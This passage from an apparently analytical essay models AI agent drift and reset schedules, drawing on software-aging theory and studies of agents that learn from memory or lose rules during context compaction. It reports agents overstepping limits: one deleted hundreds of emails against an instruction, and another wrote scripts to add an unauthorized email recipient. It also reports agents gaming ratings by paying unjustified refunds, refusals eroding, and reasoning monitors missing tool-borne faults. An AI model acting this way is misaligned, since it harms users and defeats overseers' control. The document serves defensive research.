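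The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, less than half the time to failure. It estimated the cost at one hour of work, or $85, per airplane. Starting the four units at different times would also have kept them from failing together, much as staggered recovery does for the aging bugs that Castro and Liskov discuss. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced the repeated power-downs with a requirement to install new software. Restarts were a stopgap for both the Patriot and the 787 because engineers could find and correct the faulty code. Drift in an AI agent may have no faulty line to correct, in which case the operator has to keep resetting the agent.

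### Software rejuvenation

Engineers call this kind of problem software aging, meaning that a program's state gets worse as it runs. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan list the main causes as exhaustion of memory and other resources, data corruption, and accumulated numerical errors. The standard preventive measure is software rejuvenation. Huang, Kintala and colleagues define it in *Software rejuvenation* (1995) as stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. They used it on a system that collected billing data at the telephone company AT&T.

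Few programs age as predictably as the Patriot's did, so Huang and colleagues modeled aging with probabilities. A program starts in a healthy state and after some time enters a failure-prone state, in which it still works but may fail at any moment. The program returns to the healthy state either when it fails and is repaired or when the operator restarts it before it fails. A planned restart also interrupts the service, but it usually takes less time than a repair, and the operator can schedule it for when demand is low.

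Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (2000), extended this model to calculate the best time for a restart. If the operator waits for a time t after the program becomes failure-prone, the average cost per unit of time is, in simplified notation,

C(t) = [F(t) × A + (1 − F(t)) × B] ÷ L(t)

where F(t) is the probability that the program fails before the restart, A is the average cost of a failure, B is the average cost of a planned restart, and L(t) is the average length of the whole cycle from one healthy start to the next. Waiting longer spreads the cost over a longer cycle, but it also makes the expensive outcome more likely.

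Dohi and colleagues proved that the best restart policy depends on how the failure rate changes once the program becomes failure-prone. If the rate rises, there may be an optimal time to wait before restarting. If it is constant or falls, the operator should either restart the program as soon as it becomes failure-prone or never restart it. With a constant rate, a program that has been failure-prone for a week is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just entered that state, so if restarting is worthwhile next week, it is equally worthwhile now.

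The same reasoning shows why restarts are useless for a system that does not age. Two hypothetical servers each fail once every 20 days on average. A repair takes two hours and a planned restart takes five minutes. The steady server is equally likely to fail on any day. The aging server never fails in its first ten days, then fails at a constant rate and lasts another ten days on average.

| | Downtime without planned restarts | Downtime with a restart every ten days |
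|---|---|---|
| Steady server | 6 minutes a day | 6.5 minutes a day |
| Aging server | 6 minutes a day | 0.5 minutes a day |

Restarting the steady server doesn't change its chance of failing tomorrow, so the restarts only add downtime. If a system's failure rate fell with age, restarts would make failures more frequent. Both servers have the same average time between failures, so that average alone can't justify a restart schedule.

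Aging can also have more than one stage. *A CTMDP Modeling for Multi-Stage Software Aging and Rejuvenation* (Wang and Machida, 2024) analyzes a program that passes through two failure-prone stages, with a higher failure rate in the later one. The faster a restart is compared with a repair, the earlier the stage at which the operator should restart.

### From the Patriot to AI agents

The software around an agent can age like any other software. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) tested four applications written by language models and found that memory use rose in all of them under long workloads. Conventional restarts suit that problem. Scheduled restarts are harder to apply to the agent's own behavior, but dividing the tolerance by the drift rate still gives an interval if the rate is reasonably steady. The interval can be measured by usage instead of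 hours. Trivedi and colleagues point out that idle software is unlikely to age, and the Apache web server replaces its processes after a certain number of requests. An operator could similarly reset an agent after a certain number of sessions.

Agents have no single known rate of drift. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran agents with fixed weights through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions and tested what they still knew. Among agents that kept their own notes, 76 percent of facts were missing from memory by session 50 with the model gpt-4o-mini, 9 percent with gpt-6-luna and 1 percent with claude-haiku-5.5. A restart interval calculated for one combination of model and memory system may therefore be badly wrong for another. Where the rate varies, the operator has to calculate the interval by dividing the tolerable drift by the fastest plausible rate,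 but random drift may have no firm maximum rate.

The pattern of decline varies too. Agents that repeatedly rewrite a memory of limited size kept losing facts as their history grew, much as the Patriot's clock error grew with running time. Agents that extract facts from each conversation had most of their losses when writing the facts to memory. At session 30, the experimenters replaced the model that maintained the memory, and one type of agent lost a further 64 percent of its stored facts. A timer that counts sessions since the last reset does not protect against losses triggered by an event like this.

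Drift in these agents, like the Patriot's, often gave no warning. One simple system stored its whole history and searched it for relevant passages. As similar entries accumulated, it rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Zhu and colleagues caution that their instructions asked only for a value, which discouraged the agents from answering that they didn't know.

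The largest difference is what a restart destroys. Rebooting a Patriot set its clock back to zero, and the crew lost nothing they needed. Resetting an agent may delete what it has learned about its work, and if its problem is that it has been losing facts, clearing its memory deletes the rest. Dohi and colleagues assume that a restart returns a program to its original condition and that this is the best condition it can be in. But a new agent may make more mistakes than one that has worked for the same customer for a month. Its failure rate would then fall before it rose, and resetting it too often would keep it inexperienced.

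An operator who doesn't know the drift rate can still estimate a schedule from experience. Dohi and colleagues offer a method that works directly from a record of failure times, without assuming a particular distribution of failures. But every program in the record must have been observed until it failed, and scheduled resets cut most of those observations short. The operator would have to run some test copies without resets, on work where mistakes do no harm, until they crossed the tolerance. The waiting time in the model also starts when a program becomes failure-prone, which may be impossible to observe in a drifting agent. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan describe a later version that doesn't need this information and restarts the program at fixed intervals, which a Patriot crew could have done with only a watch.

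## Agents that learn after deployment: retraining and stored memory

A restart helps an aging program because the program works best when it has just started. But some AI agents are supposed to improve with use, so their operators let them change. An agent can learn by retraining its model, or by storing lessons from past tasks and reading them before new ones.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this learning also causes unintended and unwanted changes in behavior, which they call misevolution. No attacker shaped what the agents learned in the retraining and memory experiments, so the results are directly relevant to behavioral drift.

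### Gradual decline under retraining

Absolute-Zero is one of the retraining methods Shao and colleagues studied. A model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results, while a program checks the answers. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, this way for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they measured how safely the models responded to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The responses became steadily less safe as training went on.

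They also tested four models that Absolute-Zero's developers had already trained, and all four were less safe than the originals. One of them, a programming model, gave safe answers to 70.5 percent of the HarmBench requests before training and 63.5 percent afterward. When asked to write malicious code, the same model refused 31.3 percent of requests before training and 0.6 percent afterward. An operator who set a tolerance only for the HarmBench score would have seen a modest change, even though the model had almost stopped refusing to write malicious code.

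The problems the model wrote for itself contained no harmful content, so filtering the training data for such content would not have helped. To look for the cause, Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions from a training run and taught the original model to imitate them. After this, only 52.25 percent of the model's answers were safe, compared with 63.5 percent after training with Absolute-Zero's own method. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to perform well at the task is a main cause.

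A steady decline is the easiest kind of drift to handle with scheduled recovery. The operator can reload the approved weights from storage before the decline reaches the tolerance. Dividing the tolerance by the rate of decline gives the interval between reloads, as it did for the Patriot. But Shao and colleagues smoothed their published curves, and smoothing can make a small jump look like a slope. Individual checks may also show very little change. Another of the four finished models went from 256 safe answers out of 400 to 238, a loss of 18, which is less than one per check over 20 checks.

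### A sudden change through memory

Stored lessons had a larger effect on SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a much bigger Qwen model. SE-Agent spent three rounds on 50 real software problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then gave it those strategies along with 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 87 of the requests (54.4 percent), compared with 159 (99.4 percent) without the strategies.

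Unlike those two measurements, a second experiment showed how the change unfolded. It followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. In each round, a language model wrote a customer's request, and the agent chose an action, such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or paying a refund. An evaluator, also a language model, then rated the response. The agent stored the ratings and could see in later rounds how often each action had succeeded. Every ten rounds, the experimenters gave it ten test requests.

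The agent's behavior stayed stable until the check at round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

The agent's records may explain why one event had so much influence. If the agent had paid few refunds before, a single high rating would have given refunds an excellent success rate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which an agent stores episodes that earned good feedback, retrieves them for similar tasks, and applies what worked under particular conditions much more broadly.

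*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of drift, instead argues that such biases build up as similar memories accumulate under biased feedback, rather than arising from isolated errors. The two accounts may be compatible, since the service agent had already spent 50 rounds learning which actions earned good ratings. A rerun without the refund would show whether the refund was necessary. The timeline is also weak evidence for a general pattern, because each check used only ten requests, so one changed answer moved the result by ten percentage points.

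A broader test found that six past experiences in memory can be enough to make an agent act unsafely. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three successful and three failed experiences. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy, and the agent paid a refund. Seven models gave unsafe responses in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The experimenters chose the experiences to favor a bad action, so the figure does not show how often ordinary memories lead to unsafe responses. The models differed widely. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14.

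### Drift from harmless experience

The coding agent could have refused less often simply because its instructions in the second test were longer and told it to learn from past successes, rather than because of what its memory contained. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked for an effect of length. They let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. With GPT-4o as the model, harmful requests to a web-browsing agent succeeded 37 percent of the time before it had any experience and 51 percent afterward. When the researchers replaced the memories with equally long extra instructions, the success rate was 38 percent.

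They also read cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out a task, and they seem to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Retrieving more memories at a time made agents less safe, even though every memory was harmless.

Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern of drift from the service agent's when they tested seven models on household tasks every 20 steps as the models' memories grew. The success rate of harmful requests rose sharply at the start and then leveled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Memory can therefore cause rapid drift without a single triggering incident. In the experiments so far, retraining produced gradual drift, while stored memory produced both an early rise and a jump triggered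 by one event.

### Pairing learning agents with agents that do not learn

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) ran each learning agent alongside an otherwise similar agent that could not update itself, because comparing an agent before and after learning cannot show whether a particular failure came from the learning or from chance. Both agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, finances and health records.

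The benchmark has 48 task sequences, each with five learning tasks and five safety tests. In each sequence, the agent can change either its standing instructions, the way it handles memory, or its reusable tools and skills. The learning tasks are ordinary requests that reward speed or completeness. The experimenters then switch learning off and test whether the agent applies its new habits where they do harm. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

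The 720 tests covered three models and three kinds of update, with 80 tests for each combination. The learning agents completed 47.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the paired agents. The learning agents failed on safety in 316 tests, and the paired agents in none.

That zero results from the test design. An automated search rewrites each test up to five times to find a version on which the learning agent fails and its partner stays safe. The 316 failures show that useful updates can cause harm later, but 43.9 percent is not the failure rate of deployed agents. Das and colleagues also report results for every version the search tried, including those it rejected.

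| Result across 3,435 attempts by each agent | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the learning agent failed | 514 |
| Only the paired agent failed | 242 |

The learning agents failed in 32 percent of attempts and the paired agents in 24 percent. This is a fairer comparison, and it shows that agents can be unsafe without having learned anything. An operator still can't use these figures as base rates for choosing f, because the tasks came from a search meant to provoke failures.

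The benchmark suggests looking first at tools and skills, because updates to them led to failures in 134 of 240 tests, compared with 93 for standing instructions and 89 for memory. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before it acts. In tests on the model Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and raised false alarms on 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8 percent of the harmful outputs that came from tools, because the reasoning can look ordinary when the fault is inside the tool. A monitor like this could trigger early resets, as peer reports do in the firewall that Sousa and colleagues designed, but scheduled resets would still have to handle the faults it missed.

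### Repairs that stop short of a reset

The third assumption of the mobile adversary model is that recovery works. Shao and colleagues tried two repairs that let an agent keep what it had learned. They gave a retrained model a short phase of safety training on 1,000 pairs of responses, and they instructed agents with memory to treat memories as reference only and to decide independently.

| Repair | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair |
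|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Safe answers to 400 harmful requests | 256 | 238 | 251 |
| "Reference only" | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | 159 | 87 | 107 |
| "Reference only" | Unsafe responses in the 40 written cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

Safety training recovered most of a small loss. The instruction recovered less than a third of either large loss, though the coding agent solved as many software problems with the instruction as without it. Neither repair returned an agent to its approved behavior, so an agent would still count as faulty after its "recovery" if the tolerance lay between its repaired level and its original one.

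Blocking bad actions has a similar weakness. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that guards that block an action usually leave in place the memory that prompted it. The agent may try the same action again whenever a similar task comes up.

An operator could delete only the bad memories, but would first have to find them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in stored records spread to similar tasks, and proposed deleting records that have rarely been used or have led to poor results. Such a rule might well keep the service agent's record of the refund, because the refund had earned a high rating. Das and colleagues could trace failures to an agent's learning as a whole, but say that tracing them to a particular update would also require comparing the agent with one that differs only in that update.

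Even if an operator deletes the right entry, the agent may keep the faulty lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty lesson, then draws the same lesson again from its record of those actions. If an operator deleted the service agent's record of the first refund, the agent might still have ten later refunds on file, all well rated. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that selective recovery becomes difficult once an agent has rewritten an experience or built it into something else. In its example, a coding agent turns a way around a permission check into a general repair skill, which it can use without retrieving the original memory.

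*More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes that agents store only what they did and how it turned out, and work out fresh guidance for each task. Agents built this way succeeded more often on new tasks than those with the other memory designs tested. Because they don't store the guidance, a faulty rule doesn't stay in memory, but the old records can still lead the agent to the same mistake.

An agent can also screen lessons before storing them. The method in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each proposed update first, and its best settings improved performance by roughly 9 to 12 percent, with harmful update rates of 2.5 to 4.5 percent. If each stored update had an independent 2.5 percent chance of being harmful, an agent that stored 50 of them would still have about a 72 percent chance of holding at least one harmful update. Screening would therefore slow the arrival of faults and make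 a reset schedule easier to design, but the agent would still need resets.

### What a full reset discards

Clearing the memory or reloading the original weights removes the drift, but also everything else the agent learned. The strategies that weakened the coding agent's refusals also raised the number of software problems it solved from 23 to 30 out of 50. The Absolute-Zero model that lost 18 safe answers improved from 64.8 to 74.4 percent on a mathematics test. A reset also undoes these gains, because they come from the same memories or training as the harmful effects.

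A reset may even remove memories that help keep an agent safe. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents a mix of harmless and harmful tasks, memories of past refusals limited the decline in safety. Those memories also made the agents refuse some harmless requests, so an operator might have reasons both to keep them and to clear them.

Returning to a recent version that passes its tests would lose less than returning to the original. Shao and colleagues recommend that operators keep dated versions of an agent, mark the safe ones and practice restoring them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested a similar policy on small programs that control what an agent may do. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. If the current program failed its tests, the system switched to an earlier one that passed, or paused if none did.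 The final programs were all fully correct and kept average savings of more than 43 percent, excluding testing.

However, the tests had to be current. Some of the optimized programs saved money by reusing the stored answer to a permission check. This was safe until the experimenters introduced permissions that somebody else could withdraw without the program detecting it. Of 24 programs optimized by the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. In a related experiment, a system that ranked programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one in 22 of 48 runs, even though a correct version was available each time. An agent's approved state can thus become faulty in storage, and restoring it on schedule would then bring back the fault.

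The same experiments give some support for starting again from the original. Zhang and colleagues had language models try to repair 42 failed programs over six rounds of editing. When the models edited the failed version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original. But these programs have precise rules for what counts as correct, while a service agent's idea of when a refund is reasonable is much harder to test.

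### Reset intervals on the service agent's timeline

Suppose the unjustified refund came in round 55 and the operator clears the agent's memory at fixed intervals. Suppose also that the same customer would have appeared and received the same refund whatever the agent's memory contained.

| Memory cleared | First reset after the refund | Rounds under the bad lesson, up to round 100 |
|---|---|---|
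| Never | None | 45 |
| Every 60 rounds | After round 60 | 5 |
| Every 50 rounds | After round 100 | 45 |
| Every 25 rounds | After round 75 | 20 |
| Every 10 rounds | After round 60 | 5 |

A reset every 50 rounds would not have helped within the experiment. It would have erased 50 rounds of sound experience shortly before the refund, then left the bad lesson in place until round 100. It would have helped only from round 101 onward, when an agent without resets could have kept paying unjustified refunds indefinitely. The 60-round schedule does better only because of when the refund occurred.

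The 50-round schedule limits how long one bad lesson can last to 50 rounds. It cannot stop the agent from learning the lesson unless earlier memories helped lead it to grant the refund. If they did, clearing them after round 50 might have prevented the collapse altogether. The published timeline is not enough to tell whether they did.

Dividing the tolerance by the measured drift rate worked for the Patriot but fails for this agent. At round 50, the agent had hardly drifted, so the calculation would have given a very long interval, even though the collapse was less than ten rounds away. The agent resembles the steady server, whose chance of failing did not grow with time. Restarts were pointless for that server because somebody repaired it whenever it failed, but nobody had noticed the agent's failure, so a scheduled reset would have repaired it.

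In a group of agents, the reset interval affects how many bad lessons are active at once. Suppose that seven agents with separate memories each have a hypothetical 1 percent chance per round of learning a bad lesson, and that they reset at independent times. If each agent resets every 50 rounds, it is faulty about 21 percent of the time. Three or more agents, exceeding the fault bound of f = 2, are then faulty together about 17 percent of the time. If each agent resets every ten rounds, these figures fall to about 5 percent and 0.3 percent. The shorter interval makes the bound far more plausible, but it limits each agent to ten rounds of experience.

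Frequent resets would help less with the early rise that Zhao and colleagues found. If most of the drift happens in the first 20 steps, an agent whose memory is cleared every 50 steps would drift quickly after each reset and spend most of each cycle near its worst level. The operator would have to clear the memory before the rise, when the agent had barely begun to learn, or accept the higher level and choose f for that level.

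### How shared memory restores the drift

Operators often let several agents share one memory so that each can benefit from what the others have learned. A reset that clears only an agent's own context leaves this shared memory unchanged. If the refund lesson is stored there, the agent can retrieve it in its first task after the reset.

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a bias can pass from one agent to another through stored memory. The first agent produced several answers to each question, and an evaluator that preferred long answers chose which to keep. A second agent, whose own evaluator had no such preference, then read the stored answers. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent's answers shifted clearly toward the bias, and the shift was detectable even when only a fifth of the memories were biased. Having a language model summarize the memories reduced the effect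 by 84 percent, though summaries can lose rules that an agent needs.

Liu did not find this effect in a newer DeepSeek model or, in a single exploratory run, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Shared memory can therefore restore drift after a reset, depending on the model and the habit. *Always-On Agents* cites evidence that attacks also spread more easily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate memories.

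A lesson that does spread undermines both the fault bound and the recovery. One bad entry can make all seven agents faulty within a few rounds, and proactive recovery, which resets the agents in turn, does not remove the entry. Giving each agent a separate memory protects them only partly if they still read one another's notes.

The shared store therefore needs its own recovery procedure, with a record of which agent wrote each entry and which later entries depend on it. Clearing the whole store would remove every agent's experience. The operator could also require f + 1 agents to report a lesson from their own work before it enters the store, the same rule that Castro and Liskov's replicas use before they accept a digest. This would have kept out a lesson based on one refund, but it would also delay useful lessons that only one agent has had the chance to learn.

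## Context compaction that drops standing rules

The customer service agent that began paying unjustified refunds drifted because of something it had learned, but an agent can also drift because it loses information. A language model can only use text that fits in its fixed-size context window, and an agent that works for hours eventually fills it. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the agent's working context with a short summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which the company's model Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's servers and the agent continues from it.

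Such summaries tend to cover what the agent has done and what it should do next. They can easily omit a standing rule, meaning an instruction that applies throughout the work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

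### Violations before and after one compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens. Each test session began with a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases. The agent then did routine work until its history was long enough to compact, and finally received a request that would break the rule. A program checked whether the agent's last action had the forbidden effect. Seven models each attempted nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. Four of the conditions show the main result.

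| Condition | Sessions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in view, no compaction | 0% |
| Rule given, then one compaction | 30% |
| Rule re-inserted after compaction | 0% |

After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke one in 59 percent of sessions. These are rates per forbidden request, so they don't measure how often a deployed agent would break a rule in a month. They also depend on the summary's length limit. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7 to 28 percent.

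Another model read the summaries from five of the seven models and judged whether each still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38 percent of the 315 where the summary left it out. Some of these sessions included deliberate attempts to make the summary omit the rule, and outsiders can also cause this omission in deployed agents. An agent that has lost a rule does not always break it, and even agents that never had the rule broke it only about half the time.

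Long contexts can make models less reliable even without compaction, so Chen tested GLM-5.1 for that separately. The model never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It broke the rule 60 percent of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. The test rules out length as the cause at that size, although agents may also drift over much longer conversations without any compaction.

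Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Lost in Context Compaction* when they recreated the inbox incident with a different model. Their agent deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterward. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was gone, or 37 percent, very close to Chen's figure. It also did so in two of the 25 where the instruction remained, so keeping the instruction did not always prevent unauthorized deletions.

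### Which rules disappear

Five of Chen's nine rules were the kind a company might set for itself, such as writing emails only in English or deploying software only in one region. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four matched norms that developers already train into models, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. Training stores these norms in the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change, while a company's own rule may exist only in the context.

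An operator who tested agents only with standard harmful requests would therefore miss most of this drift. Checking the quality of the agents' work may not reveal it either. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding and research agents for hours and varied how often they compacted. For two models with large context windows, task scores hardly changed, because the agents could reread their own files, which showed their progress but did not contain the rules.

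Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what the agent should leave alone. In their own experiments, summaries lost rules even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which seldom includes prohibitions. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes the wider problem of losing information without any component reporting an error.

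### One summarizer for the whole group

Chen had three models write summaries and gave each summary to all three as agents, to find out whether the model writing the summary or the model acting on it was responsible. The test used the five company rules, with 15 sessions for each combination. The last column is a separate calculation for seven agents, which assumes that each agent independently breaks the rule with the average probability for its row.

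| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent | Chance that three or more of seven break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 90% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 82% |

In the main experiment, GLM looked like the safest agent and DeepSeek like one of the worst. But GLM broke the rules in about half of the sessions when another model wrote its summary, while DeepSeek broke them in only 13 percent when it used GLM's summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. That is slightly too strong, since Claude did much better than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Still, switching to GLM's summaries had a larger effect than any change of agent.

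A shared summarizer can therefore be a common cause of failure in a group of agents. Suppose the seven agents that vote on payments have a standing rule against approving anything over $100. The operator might run them on different models, hoping that they will fail separately, but send all their histories to one cheap model for summarizing. If that model tends to leave out spending limits, the number of faulty agents depends mainly on the summarizer, and running the agents on different models gives little protection. The faulty agents would also fail in the same direction, by approving payments they should reject, and five of them are enough for the group to approve a payment.

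The calculation in the table is probably too favorable to f = 2, because it treats the seven losses as independent. Agents doing the same work under the same rule give the summarizer similar histories, so it may well keep or drop the rule for all of them together.

Agents can end up sharing a summarizer without anyone deciding that they should. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, has each agent's own model write the summary unless the user names another, so seven agents on one model would share a summarizer. The summarizing software also affects whether rules survive. GLM preserved the rules in Chen's setup, but violations with GLM reached 70 percent when Chen used a summarizing component from the published library LangMem. An update to such a library could change how every agent in a group loses its rules, even if no model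 has changed.

Using different summarizers would make the losses less correlated, but the operator would have to test each one first. Based on the table, a group using all three summarizers would do worse than one using only GLM.

### A step that looks like a slope

The loss of a rule can look gradual when it is measured across a group of agents. Suppose the seven agents fill their contexts at different rates, so that a different one compacts each day and loses the spending rule. The share of forbidden payments that the group rejects would fall from 100 percent to 86, then 71, then 57, a steady decline of about 14 points a day. Yet each agent would have followed the rule until its own compaction and lost it all at once.

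The same effect appears in averages over many runs. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth. The curve rises smoothly, but a single agent loses whole rules at particular compactions. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule that has disappeared rarely comes back. Models differed here too: Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary on average and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. (The missing rules don't explain why some of these agents cheated, because the cheating started before the first compaction.)

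Chen likewise found that violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction. An agent that keeps its rules through the first round may still lose them in a later one, so one successful test is not enough.

The mobile adversary model can handle the sudden loss of a rule more easily than gradual drift. An agent either has the rule in its context or doesn't, so the operator doesn't need to choose a tolerance on a continuous scale. The operator also knows in advance when the loss could happen, unlike with a virus infection or a bad lesson about refunds. By default, Inspect compacts the context when the window is 90 percent full, and OpenAI lets developers set a threshold in tokens. The agent's log can record every compaction.

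### Ending the epoch at the compaction

An operator could therefore align epochs with compactions. Thresholds alone would do this poorly, because seven agents reading the same long document might all cross the threshold within minutes. But a programming guide from Anthropic shows how the operator's own code can trigger compaction, for example each time an agent has handled a set number of customer tickets. The operator could then let only two of the seven agents compact at a time and check both before the next pair begins.

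Under that schedule, at most two agents would be without the rule at any moment, as long as the checks work. The operator could therefore rely on the fault bound f = 2 for this cause without measuring how fast agents drift. The schedule resembles Castro and Liskov's rule that no more than f replicas recover at once. The shared summarizer would still be a common cause of faults, but it could affect only two agents before a check. If the checks missed the loss, the schedule would only spread the losses over time, and all seven agents could be faulty after four turns.

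The check is simple if the spending rule has a fixed wording. Its text should be the same for every agent, unlike their memories, so a program can compare it character by character with the approved copy. A paraphrase in the summary is harder to judge. In some systems the operator cannot read the summary at all. OpenAI, for example, describes its compacted item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The operator would then have to give the agent a harmless test request, or add the rule again regardless of what the summary contains.

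### Re-inserting the rule

In Chen's proposed repair, the software that runs the agent keeps the rules in a protected store, leaves them out of compaction, and inserts their exact text after every summary. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents did not become overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was somewhere in an uncompacted context.

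According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent already reloads its system prompt (the instructions set before the conversation starts) and the project's main instruction file from disk after each compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders are summarized with the rest of the conversation and reloaded when the agent next opens a matching file. Whether a rule survives compaction can therefore depend on where the operator puts it. In Chen's tests, compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in a preserved system prompt, but raised it by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was in memory.

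Re-insertion works only for rules that somebody can quote, so it cannot restore an understanding that the agent picked up from examples, or a limit that a user mentioned in passing and nobody recorded. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any rules into a separate list. The list kept more than 90 percent of the rules, compared with an average of 17 percent for the ordinary summaries they tested. But if all seven agents rely on one such model, it becomes another common cause of failure, because a rule it overlooks may be missing for all of them.

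An agent may also disregard a rule that has been restored to its context. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction after compaction in their inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary may be part of the reason. In one session they describe, it had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete emails, so the restated rule contradicted the rest of the context. Chen's zero came from other models and self-contained requests, so it may not carry over to every agent.

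Chen also found that violations rose from zero to 17 percent when a recent message that appeared to come from the operator withdrew the rule. Labeling the rule as protected only reduced violations to 10 percent. A model cannot reliably tell a genuine policy change from a false one if both arrive as text in its context, so Chen recommends a separate, trusted channel for rule changes.

An important rule should not depend on the agent's context alone. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which studies similar losses, treats keeping rules in view as a complement to hard enforcement, not a replacement for it. For example, the payment system could refuse any transfer above $100 that lacks a person's approval, even if the agents voted for it.

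### Re-insertion compared with a full reset

Re-inserting a dropped rule repairs only that fault, so the agent keeps its task, its notes and what it has learned about its customers, which a full reset would discard. Re-insertion also works sooner. If the rule returns before the agent's next action, the agent never acts without it. With weekly resets, an agent that lost the rule the day after a reset would work without it for six days.

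But re-inserting the rules leaves other faults in place. An agent that has learned to pay refunds for high ratings will still have that lesson after compaction if the summary or the agent's memory preserves it. A summary that misstates the task also stays in the context. Such an agent resembles Bonomi and colleagues' "cured" node, which runs the right program from an invalid state. Re-insertion can therefore make full resets less urgent, but it cannot replace them where drift has other causes.

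Clearing an agent's context removes the good instructions along with the bad ones, so a full reset returns the agent to its approved state only once it has the right task and rules again. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent whose context was reset mid-task. The agent then pursued an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, but never ran them. This is a single case, and the report doesn't establish why the agent changed course.

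Zava recommends keeping the assignment, the permitted actions and the date permission expires in a record that the agent can read but not change. The system reloads this record after every reset or compaction, before the agent can use its tools. Operators can test this with harmless data by forcing a reset just before the agent acts, once with its permissions intact and once after withdrawing a permission it needs. The agent should continue within its original limits in the first test and stop in the second.

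## Drift over long conversations and the stochastic models fitted to it

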